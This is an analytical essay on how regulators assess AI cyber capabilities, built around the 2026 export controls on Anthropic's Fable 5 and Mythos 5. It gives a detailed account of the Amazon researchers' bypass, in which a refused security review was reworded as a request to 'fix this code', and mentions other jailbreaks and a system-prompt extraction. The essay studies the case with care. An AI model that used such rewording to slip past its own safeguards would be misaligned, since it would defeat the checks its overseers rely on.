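# How regulators judge the cyber capabilities of AI models they lack the expertise to assess, and how this affects enforcement

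## What an official has to judge when an AI model can find software flaws

AI models can now find flaws in software, write fixes, and write code that shows a flaw is real. Defenders need all of this, but attackers can use much of it too. How can an official who is not a security specialist tell ordinary maintenance from help with an attack, and how do mistakes affect enforcement?

The main case began on 12 June 2026, when the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic, after learning that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's protections. It lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The arguments about this case, and about older ones that didn't involve AI, depend on a few technical terms, and one small example can explain most of them.

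### One flaw, from review to test

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to make the software do something its owner does not want. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference page from a US centre that has coordinated the handling of such flaws since 1988, lists effects ranging from exposure of private data to bodily injury. Many known vulnerabilities have an entry in a public catalogue, and both the entry and its number are called a CVE.

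A hypothetical server offers an "echo" function. A client sends a short text to check that the connection works, and the server sends the same text back. The first byte of each message gives the text's length.

```c
int echo(const unsigned char *msg, size_t received) {
    if (received == 0) return -1;        /* nothing arrived */
    size_t claimed = msg[0];             /* length the sender states */
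    return send_back(msg + 1, claimed);  /* returns number of bytes sent */
}
```

A reviewer who reads this notices that the function never checks `claimed`, a length the sender chose, against `received`, the number of bytes that arrived. Someone who sends four letters and states a length of 200 gets back the four letters plus 196 bytes of whatever the server had stored next to them in memory.

The repair is one line, placed just before the last:

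```c
    if (claimed > received - 1) return -1;  /* states more than arrived */
```

The programmer then writes a test, so that nobody removes the line by accident next year:

```c
unsigned char msg[] = { 200, 'p', 'i', 'n', 'g' };
assert(echo(msg, sizeof msg) == -1);     /* the server must refuse */
```

On the old code, `echo` returns 200 and the test fails. On the repaired code, it returns −1 and the test passes. Finding the flaw, fixing it and checking the fix make up the find-fix-test loop, which programmers often have reason to run. MITRE's *CWE-130*, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses, describes this mistake, and GCVE, a vulnerability database, links 222 vulnerabilities to it.

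The five bytes in the test are also a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that a vulnerability is real. If someone sends them over a network to a server still running the old code, it will send back 196 bytes of its memory. The programmer cannot leave these bytes out, because a test that doesn't trigger the flaw would pass on the old code and so couldn't show that the repair changed anything.

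Security researchers and governments both ask for a proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw can be triggered. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) warns that a patch can pass a project's ordinary tests while the flaw stays open, and cites PyYAML, a Python library whose incomplete fix later let attackers run code. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), a patch counts only if the program survives ten runs of each proof of concept without a security-related crash and still passes its other tests. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 for AI systems that find and repair flaws on their own. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contest awarded one to two points for an input that triggers a flaw and three to six for a working patch. Two US agencies, CISA (civilian cyber defence) and the NSA (signals intelligence),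 advise companies to state what proof of concept they want from outside researchers, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

Checking a security patch carefully can involve writing several attacks, rather than a single test. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in plexus-utils, a library that unpacks archives into a chosen folder. A malicious archive could write files outside that folder. A 2016 fix rejected any file whose path did not begin with the folder's path. If the folder was called `target`, however, the fix still allowed files into a neighbouring folder called `target_EVIL`, because its path begins with the same characters. The maintainers closed that gap more than nine years later. To catch such cases, Iranmanesh and colleagues had one AI agent patch a program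 and another attack the patched version, across 101 catalogued vulnerabilities. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a different working exploit after the patch had blocked the original one. An official who sees a log of a model repeatedly writing attacks against the same program may therefore be looking at thorough maintenance.

What would a criminal who got hold of the echo test still lack?

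- A reachable target. Somebody has to be running the unpatched server, with the echo function open to outsiders. The code review alone does not establish this.
- A reliable exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability to gain an effect such as access or control. Most 196-byte scraps of memory are worthless. The attacker has to repeat the request, recognise a password or key when one turns up, and make the method work on servers that differ from the test machine.
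- Access that lasts. A stolen key has to open something, and the attacker then has to widen that access and keep it without anyone noticing.

Security professionals have long graded the distance between a proof of concept and a working exploit. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* reproduces an older scale on which proof-of-concept code might need "substantial hand tuning by a skilled attacker" before it worked on real systems. The current scale separates flaws that have only a published proof of concept from those that attackers have targeted or that have ready-made attack kits. These grades assume that a person does the tuning. If a model can do it, the step from proof of concept to exploit gets much shorter, so whether a given model can do it should be measured.

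### Four questions inside one

An official told that a model "can hack" has to answer four separate questions: what the model is able to do, what its safeguards let through, what that adds to tools people already have, and who is using it. One answer can be worrying while another is reassuring.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but they differ in their users and in their safeguards, the measures that stop a deployed model from helping with harmful tasks. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. That claim gives an official a reason to worry about the capability of both products. Anthropic put its strongest safeguards on Fable 5, which is for the general public. It put fewer on Mythos 5 and released it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for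 defensive security work.

Some safeguards work through training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Others are separate from the model, such as safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and let harmful ones through. For Fable 5, Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. In the categories Anthropic published after the controls ended, fixing an already identified vulnerability is benign. Finding one that other tools can find is low-risk, though the classifiers still block a large share of such requests. Developing an exploit is high-risk and blocked. The echo example above is hard to sort into these categories because its eight lines of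 code involve both finding and fixing a vulnerability, and its test could be classified as either fixing a vulnerability or developing an exploit.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic also distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only get a user into the safety margin, where the blocked requests were probably harmless. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant, and said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. These claims come from the company whose product was at stake, but the distinctions are still useful, because "someone jailbroke the model" could mean that the user got help with debugging that is normally blocked, or that they got a working chain of attacks.

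Uplift is what a model adds to a user's ability beyond the tools that user already has. Developers use it to define their danger thresholds. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets the cyber threshold at the point where a model, "beyond other publicly available research or tools", lets a moderately skilled person discover new high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another without it. A quicker method is a baseline comparison, where testers run the same task on other available models or tools to see whether the result is new.

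How much a model helps attackers depends on the baseline it is compared with. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could find it then, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal. A model with the same ability today gives them nothing, because every scanner already detects the flaw. But a regulator could reasonably choose a different baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses attackers who make little or no use of AI. A new model may add a lot by that standard even if it adds almost nothing to what last month's models could do. If every developer compares its model only with its rivals' latest, each release can look harmless while attackers as a group grow steadily more able. An official should therefore ask which baseline a claim of "no uplift" uses before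 giving it any weight.

The uplift from AI varies by type of cyberattack, so no single figure covers it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combined estimates from human experts and from language models playing experts. The models of the time raised the estimated risk most in a phishing scenario, where they helped write personalised emails. In one espionage scenario and one ransomware scenario, the estimated risk was lower with AI than without it. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, and they predate the 2026 models, but they show why an official needs to know which attack an assessor has in mind.

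Finally, an official has to judge who is using the model, which the code doesn't show. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses, and it follows the same steps as a criminal attack: getting in, gaining privileges and moving from one machine to the next. Anthropic concedes that the two differ only in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and it blocks such requests on Fable 5 until it can limit them to people it trusts. To judge who is using the model, an official needs contracts, identity checks and lists of approved customers, which a test of the model's skill doesn't provide.

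### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can raise a false alarm by acting against something harmless, or miss a threat by failing to act against something dangerous. Reducing one kind of error usually makes the other more common.

A little arithmetic shows why caution can be reasonable even on thin evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the harm that a restriction would prevent if the danger is real. Restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of *pM*. Restriction is the better choice when

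*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

An official who thinks *M* is fifty times *F* should act once the probability reaches about 2%. This is a reasonable argument for restricting a model before investigating it, and an official can follow it without bad faith or ignorance.

Applying the formula also takes expertise. *M* counts only the harm that the restriction would actually prevent, so if ten other models can do the same thing, *M* is small even if the capability looks frightening. *F* includes both the company's lost sales and the harm from attacks on flaws that the restriction stops defenders from repairing. An official who cannot read the technical evidence will tend to estimate *p* from the report's vocabulary.

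That vocabulary is a poor guide to severity. GCVE lists a flaw in Jetty, a web server, under the same weakness as the echo example and notes that it has "no known exploit scenario". MITRE lists that weakness as the first in the chain of weaknesses behind Heartbleed, a flaw that could expose servers' private encryption keys. Both flaws are catalogued as vulnerabilities, but only Heartbleed would seriously worry a specialist. The word "jailbreak" is just as unhelpful. 0DIN, a security firm that catalogues jailbreaks, counted 11 that worked on Fable 5 and 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model. The firm calls 11 a minimum because its testing stopped when Anthropic suspended access, and the count doesn't measure how much each jailbreak unlocks. Still, someone who hears that a model has been jailbroken will naturally think it is an emergency unless they have a baseline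 for comparison, such as the 130 jailbreaks that worked on its predecessor.

Specialists can mislead in the other direction by treating a behaviour as safe because defenders rely on it. Katie Moussouris, a co-author of the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the behaviour behind the June controls was the loop "defenders run every day". That is correct, but it doesn't prove the behaviour is safe, because defenders also break into networks every day, with permission. Anthropic's list of prohibited uses includes techniques, such as evading antivirus software, that it admits defenders use regularly. It prohibits them because they are far more useful to attackers.

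Routine work can also become dangerous when a model does it with enough skill or speed. Reviewing code for flaws is routine, but a model might find a flaw in widely used software that no other tool can find. Anthropic tries to block that on Fable 5 while allowing much other code review. The danger also depends on timing. A proof of concept is of little use to an attacker once everyone has patched the flaw, but CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* warns that knowledge of a vulnerability can help adversaries when the people running the software have no remedy. Some connected devices have to be physically replaced before they are safe. Criminal and state-associated groups already use AI in their operations, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026 as summarised by Inside Privacy, a legal blog.

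So the claim that a behaviour is ordinary needs the same check as the claim that it is alarming, and even a comparison with weaker models shows less than it seems to. Suppose testers give the echo function to five weaker models and all five find the missing length check. This shows that the output was nothing new. But the testers would still have to try the same prompting technique with the strongest model on code where the other five find nothing to learn what it could find there.

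## The Fable 5 report: a request to fix code, read as a bypass

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday night it had withdrawn both from every customer to comply with a US government directive. The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found that Fable 5 would do a task it had just refused if they reworded the request.

AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, described Mythos 5 in its launch notice as "the same model without those safety classifiers". When a classifier on Fable 5 blocks a request, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. So only the safeguards keep the public from using the hacking skill of Mythos 5, and any gap in them deserves attention. Amazon was well placed to look for gaps. It has invested billions in Anthropic, supplies much of Anthropic's computing, sells Fable 5 to its customers and belongs to Project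 Glasswing, which gives it access to the Mythos models.

### What the Amazon researchers did

Amazon does not appear to have published the report. Its only comment in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) was that it does not share the details of its discussions with governments. The fullest public account of the method comes from Katie Moussouris, who got a copy from Anthropic and wrote about it for Luta Security, the company she runs. By her account the researchers worked in four steps:

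1. They collected open-source code with known CVEs and wrote some new code in which they deliberately planted vulnerabilities.
2. They gave the code to three models, Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, and requested a security review, which Fable 5 declined to carry out.
3. They asked the models to "fix this code". This time Fable 5 complied.
4. Through several further steps, done by hand, they turned the output into scripts that test the patches.

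The third step works because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Anyone can compare the repaired file with the original to see which lines changed, and those lines usually reveal the flaw. In the echo example, the added line shows that the old code never checked the sender's stated length. A request to fix code therefore produces much of the same information as a request to review it, whatever the requester's intent.

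The experiment used code with known CVEs and planted flaws, so the researchers could tell immediately whether a model had found the right flaw. But it could not show whether Fable 5 would find flaws that nobody knew about, which is the ability that makes people worry about Mythos. A model's training data may also have included the known CVEs and their fixes. Planted flaws avoid that problem, though they may be easier to spot than a mistake that has survived years of review.

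Moussouris has given conflicting answers on whether this was a bypass. In her own article she calls the behaviour "not a guardrail bypass", and *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026), published in Fortune, reports a similar reaction from her. Yet she also told TechCrunch that the method "is a guardrail bypass technique", a remark quoted in Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models*. She added that a bypass is often unnecessary with other models because they answer the request to look for security bugs.

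Her two answers are compatible if the first is about what the researchers obtained and the second is about how they obtained it. They got around a refusal, but in her view the help they obtained should be available to any defender. Anthropic takes nearly the same position. It describes "a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards" and places the result in the safety margin, among requests it blocks although they are probably harmless. An official who called the finding a bypass was therefore using the word as Anthropic does, and the disagreement is over how much the bypass gave access to.

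### A test script and an exploit demonstration

Moussouris writes that the researchers ended up with scripts that test patches, which sounds like maintenance. Anthropic writes that in one case the model "produced code demonstrating how the relevant vulnerability could be exploited", and that sounds like the start of an attack.

The same file can be both a test of a repair and a demonstration of an exploit. The plexus-utils library, for example, had a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside the folder a user had chosen. A script that tests the repair builds such an archive, unpacks it and checks that no files have appeared outside that folder. On the unpatched library, the same script does write a file outside the folder, which shows how someone could exploit the flaw.

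The accounts still differ on who wrote the scripts. Moussouris writes that the researchers turned the output into scripts by hand, while Anthropic says the model produced the code. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, which paraphrases Moussouris, reports that the researchers got Fable 5 itself to write the scripts. This matters because the model provided less uplift if skilled people did the difficult part. Moussouris also mentions more than one script, whereas Anthropic counts a single exploit demonstration. The other scripts may have checked a repair without triggering the flaw, or Anthropic may use a stricter definition. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic explains what the demonstration achieved. The phrase "could be exploited" covers both crashing a test program and taking control of it, which is much more serious.

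Anthropic was also slow to mention the demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the directive, Anthropic wrote that the technique had identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It had by then reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the government's action, but it did not mention the exploit code, the item most likely to worry an official. Three days later, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable 5's ability to write a proof of concept seemed to be what had alarmed the White House. Anthropic described the single demonstration on 30 June, in the post that announced the end of the controls.

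Stamos did not think the proof of concept justified the alarm. He told Axios that only Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous chain of attacks. He added that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and have it find every security bug, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise.

### Could weaker models do the same?

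Anthropic ran a baseline comparison on the tasks in the Amazon report and published the result on 30 June.

| Task from the Amazon report | Models that Anthropic names as able to do it |
|---|---|
| Find the same vulnerabilities | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 |
| Write the one exploit demonstration | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8; GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5; Kimi K2.7 |

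GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are OpenAI models. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so its presence in the second row suggests that the demonstration took little skill. Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese model that its developer, Moonshot, lets anyone download, so American export controls cannot restrict access to it. Anthropic says every model it tested could write the demonstration. The company had already said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

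This is strong evidence if the test was fair, but Anthropic, which ran it, had two products off the market at the time. It has not disclosed the number of vulnerabilities, the prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates. It names three models for the first task and eight for the second, without saying whether the smaller ones failed to find the flaws or were just left off a list that it introduces with "including". The prompts matter most, because a model has a much easier task if the tester points to the faulty line and asks for a demonstration than if the tester only hands over a whole file.

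Some outside support comes from Moussouris, who also says that other models can find the bugs in the report, though she doesn't mention running them herself. She is well qualified and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic is not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic, an interested party, chose her as a reader, and she had argued for years that export rules should spare defensive work.

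Amazon has been more guarded. Its security chief, Amy Herzog, neither repeated nor withdrew the concern in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a post that accompanied Fable 5's return. She wrote that the guardrails should above all keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research", but did not say whether her colleagues had come close to that with Fable 5. She praised the latest guardrails and thanked Anthropic. Her approval applies to the safeguards after Anthropic had changed them, and it is only modest evidence because Amazon earns money from selling the model.

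### Why the report could still look alarming

Anthropic's comparison shows that the output was ordinary, but officials may have been concerned about something else. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 finds the same bugs, because getting past its safeguards gives someone access only to GPT-5.5, whereas getting past Fable 5's might give them access to Mythos.

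Anthropic had done the most to show how dangerous that would be. In April it had judged Mythos too capable at finding vulnerabilities for a public release, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*. By then the model had found thousands of real flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system and 271 in a single version of Firefox. In June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general sale, arguing that thousands of hours of testing had shown its safeguards to be substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Amazon phoned officials two days after the launch.

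David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and formerly led the administration's work on AI, put the argument most bluntly. In a post summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. The argument is weak because it assumes that this bypass let people do that. Nothing that Moussouris or Anthropic describes amounts to operating Mythos without restriction, and if Sacks had seen evidence of that, he did not describe it.

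At least five companies besides Amazon also called senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. Axios doesn't report whether each company had run its own tests or the five were repeating what they had heard about Amazon's warning. The six warnings would be much stronger evidence if the companies had tested the model independently. CyberScoop mentions a second jailbreak claim, from an unnamed cybersecurity researcher. A researcher who uses the name Pliny the Liberator had also published what he said was Fable 5's full system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Obtaining those instructions is embarrassing for the developer, but it doesn't enable anyone to write exploits.

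Officials were also hearing about Mythos from other sources that week. Senator Mark Warner said on 11 June that General Joshua Rudd, who heads both US Cyber Command and the NSA, had told him about an authorised exercise in which Mythos broke into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours. TechSpot, which took the story from The Economist, notes that no agency has confirmed it. *The Once and Future Fable 4*, an online commentary on the affair, quotes a commentator who says that teams in such exercises nearly always start with some access to the closed network. So even if the account is accurate, it would not show that a stranger with Mythos could get in from outside. The exercise also involved Mythos, not a jailbroken Fable 5. But anyone who believed the story would expect more harm if Fable 5's safeguards failed.

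The White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities, according to a person the news site Semafor interviewed. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. The Amazon report has no bearing on who was using the restricted model, so if this suspicion was a large part of the reason for the directive, showing that the jailbreak was trivial would not have answered the government's concern.

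The most serious claim on the government's side is also the hardest to check. *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, a short summary by the AI news service AInauten, cites a WIRED report that the NSA had concluded that Fable 5's guardrails could be disabled, exposing restricted Mythos capabilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. If the summary is right, the NSA's finding goes far beyond "fix this code", which has nothing to do with chemistry or biology. The finding would also be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

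The conflict has several possible explanations. The NSA may have had a technique that it did not share with the company. It may have combined several narrow jailbreaks that Anthropic would class as minor individually. It may have concluded that the guardrails could fail in principle without having made them fail. Or the summary may have omitted a qualification that WIRED or the NSA included. Only the first explanation would clearly justify an emergency measure, though the second might, depending on what the jailbreaks unlocked. It is also unclear whether the agency reached its conclusion before the directive or afterwards, while officials were deciding on what terms Fable 5 could return.

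### How much should one bypass change an official's mind?

Leaving the NSA's evidence aside, an official on 12 June had to decide what the Amazon finding implied about the rest of Fable 5's safeguards. This depends heavily on how common minor bypasses are. Suppose an official begins with a 5% suspicion that the safeguards are weak, meaning that they would also fail on a truly dangerous task. Suppose too that weak safeguards would certainly produce a minor bypass within days, and let *q* be the chance that sound ones would do so as well. After hearing of a minor bypass, the official should believe that the safeguards are weak with probability

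0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95*q*).

These numbers are illustrative, but *q* has a large effect. An official who knows the field might set *q* at 90%, which raises the suspicion from 5% to about 5.5%. An official who takes "strong safeguards" to mean that nothing gets through might set *q* at 5%, which raises it to about 51%. If the harm a restriction would prevent is five times the harm a false alarm would do, restriction makes sense above roughly 17%, so the same report would lead the second official to restrict and the first not to.

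Specialists tend to set *q* high. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) that it is widely agreed that developers cannot fully fix jailbreaks. She thought the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to be capable of similar things. At least one administration official seems to have reasoned differently, complaining in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* treats that accusation as a sign of how little officials understood, because anyone who works closely with these models knows that people can break their safeguards. Anthropic had also said this at the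 launch.

A better-informed official might accept that every safeguard sometimes fails, and still complain that a company shouldn't sell the public a model as capable as Mythos with only a safeguard to limit it. Anthropic's own caution in April supported this view. But an official who held it should have objected to the release itself. If the potential harm is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, a suspicion of 2% is enough to justify restricting the model, and in the example the suspicion was already 5% before Amazon called. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected. Something else that week, such as Rudd's reported remark or the suspicion about China, may have changed the estimate of the harm. If so, that change was the reason for the directive, and the Amazon report was mainly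 the trigger.

### The security experts' open letter

On Sunday 14 June, a group of security professionals led by Stamos published an open letter, *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Axios counted more than 40 signatories by that evening. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports nearly 80, and SC Media counted 126 in the week after the directive. The 126 included at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. One signatory had been the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, and another had founded OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for automatically finding bugs in open-source software.

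The signatories asked the government to lift the controls and made four main claims:

- Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".
- The jailbreak only enabled secure code review, which nobody should count as an offensive capability.
- GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 can do the same.
- Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones, so the controls disarm defenders without stopping attackers.

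They also wanted future rules to be based on scientific evidence and a democratic process. Defense One (2026) reports that they asked for transparent enforcement that gives a company "appropriate time" to fix a problem.

The length of the list is weaker evidence about the Amazon report than it looks, because at most a handful of the 126 signatories could have judged the experiment from the report itself. Moussouris, who signed, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read it and that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had, though TechSpot reports Stamos saying that he had reviewed the research too. The rest of the signatories relied on Anthropic, Moussouris or the press for what the researchers did. Their experience is better evidence of how these models compare, because they use several of them every day.

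Some security specialists criticised the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, who opposed the controls, faulted some signatories for playing down hacking abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security firm Embroidery, wrote that the letter's statements "contradict each other", and pointed out that Project Glasswing kept Mythos from most defenders anyway.

The signatories' claim that the government had taken "the best models" away from defenders is in tension with their claim that these models were not uniquely good. If the gap between Mythos and its rivals is small, defenders can switch to GPT-5.5 and lose little. If it is large, defenders lose a great deal, but an attacker who gets hold of the model also gains a great deal. Any assessment must therefore use the same estimate of the gap for both the harm of a false alarm and the harm of a missed threat.

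The signatories' point about strictness has a similar problem. They recalled that Fable 5's protections were so aggressive that security workers joked about them on launch day, but security workers lose little without a model that refuses basic security work. The signatories' argument still holds for the roughly 200 Glasswing members, who lost Mythos 5 itself, and for ordinary programmers, who could no longer use Fable 5 to repair code that happened to contain a vulnerability.

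### What an outsider can check

The public accounts agree that Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues but agreed to fix it, and that the work led to at least one piece of code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic claims that weaker models could produce all of this. The officials who spoke to the press called the bypass serious, but they did not publicly rebut that claim in any specific way or describe an output that went further. On the public evidence, the output itself was not a good reason for an emergency.

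It is not yet known how well the method would work on harder code. A request to "fix this code" does not limit a model to simple flaws. Stamos's Linux kernel example concerns a single request to find every bug. A patient user could instead submit one file at a time and ask for repairs. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the flaws were simple and already known, so they would not have required one.

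An independent tester could settle this by asking Fable 5, with the safeguards it had on 12 June, to fix code whose flaws Mythos can find and Opus cannot. If Fable 5 matched Mythos, the barrier between the two products had failed, and officials were right to worry even though the first examples were trivial. If it did no better than Opus, or the request triggered the classifiers, the bypass was as minor as Anthropic claims. Amazon's researchers gave their own code to all three models, so the unpublished report may contain part of the answer.

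Publication would also show who wrote the exploit demonstration and what it did. It would not reveal the NSA's findings, which may have to stay classified, so outsiders cannot rule out that the agency had good evidence of a much worse failure. The five other companies that called officials could more easily clarify their part by saying whether they had tested Fable 5 themselves.

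## The Fable 5 decision: who advised, who decided and under what power

The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline came less than a day after Amazon's first calls to the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, using a power meant to keep American goods and technology away from foreign military intelligence. It is much less clear who had judged the technical evidence by then.

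### From Amazon's calls to the letter

Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the bypass with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. Nolan cites a Politico article that quotes an unnamed source as saying the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, officials were relying on a security test by a company that invests in Anthropic and sells its models.

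Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the five other companies that called officials had also been testing the release, but it doesn't name them or describe any of their tests.

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. Most of their claims come from unnamed sources in Axios, Fox Business and Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, but David Sacks, the presidential adviser, gave his account on X under his own name.

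| Point in dispute | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| When talks began | Officials spent hours "early Friday" trying to get the model pulled | Officials first asked for chief executive Dario Amodei around noon |
| What officials asked for | Fix the bypass or withdraw the model | Take both models down within 90 minutes, in a call at 1 p.m. |
| What they explained | A trusted partner had found a jailbreak | The call gave no details of the "national security threat" |
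| How Anthropic responded | It brushed off the concern, and Amodei refused the request | It never refused to fix anything |
| Whether Amodei was available | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |

Much of this is compatible. More than five hours passed between noon and the letter, so officials could have set a 90-minute deadline and also spent hours asking. A deadline set at 1 p.m. ran out at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter went out. Amodei took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The accounts do conflict about the morning, unless officials were talking to other Anthropic staff before they asked for Amodei.

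Anthropic may also have refused only to withdraw the model, not to fix it. Ninety minutes is long enough to switch a model off, but probably too short to change its safeguards and test the change. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have "moved to fix or pause access". According to Politico, Amodei argued in the calls that the bypass was narrow. The dispute over whether Anthropic took the risk seriously was therefore largely about how serious the risk was.

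Anthropic's complaint about missing details seems fair for the first call. It can't apply to the whole day, because Axios reports that Anthropic officials later argued about Amazon's specific method and said other models could produce the same results.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's statement, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

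### What the letter contained

Lutnick's letter was private, but journalists soon obtained it. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg, which also saw a copy, reports in an article reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary.

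The two descriptions are consistent if Lutnick stated a legal ground but left out the facts behind it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, supports that reading. It notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The letter therefore doesn't show whether officials understood Amazon's experiment.

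The document was an is-informed letter, a private notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department.

1. A standing regulation, section 744.22, requires a licence when an exporter knows that an item is meant for military intelligence in one of the listed countries, which include China, Russia and Venezuela.
2. BIS may extend the requirement by notifying a company individually. It has to find an "unacceptable risk" of such use or of diversion to it. The company itself need not know of any such user.
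3. The requirement applies as soon as the company receives the notice, with no period for public comment. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for a breach.
4. The company can apply for a licence through a BIS website, but BIS starts from a presumption that it will refuse.
5. The requirement lasts until BIS revises or withdraws it in another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

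The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send the letter. Their specialists may therefore see the evidence only after the restriction is in force, and only if the company applies for a licence.

Under the regulation, BIS has to judge whether a foreign military intelligence service might get the model. Officials instead discussed with Anthropic whether a safeguard had failed, which is relevant only as one way such a service could get it. The letter also covered Mythos 5, which was released without Fable 5's classifiers, so a flaw in them is no reason to withdraw it. Officials may have listed both products because they share an underlying model, or because they were worried about who was using Mythos.

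The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding a risk, but identifies no precedent for using that finding to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

### The statute behind it

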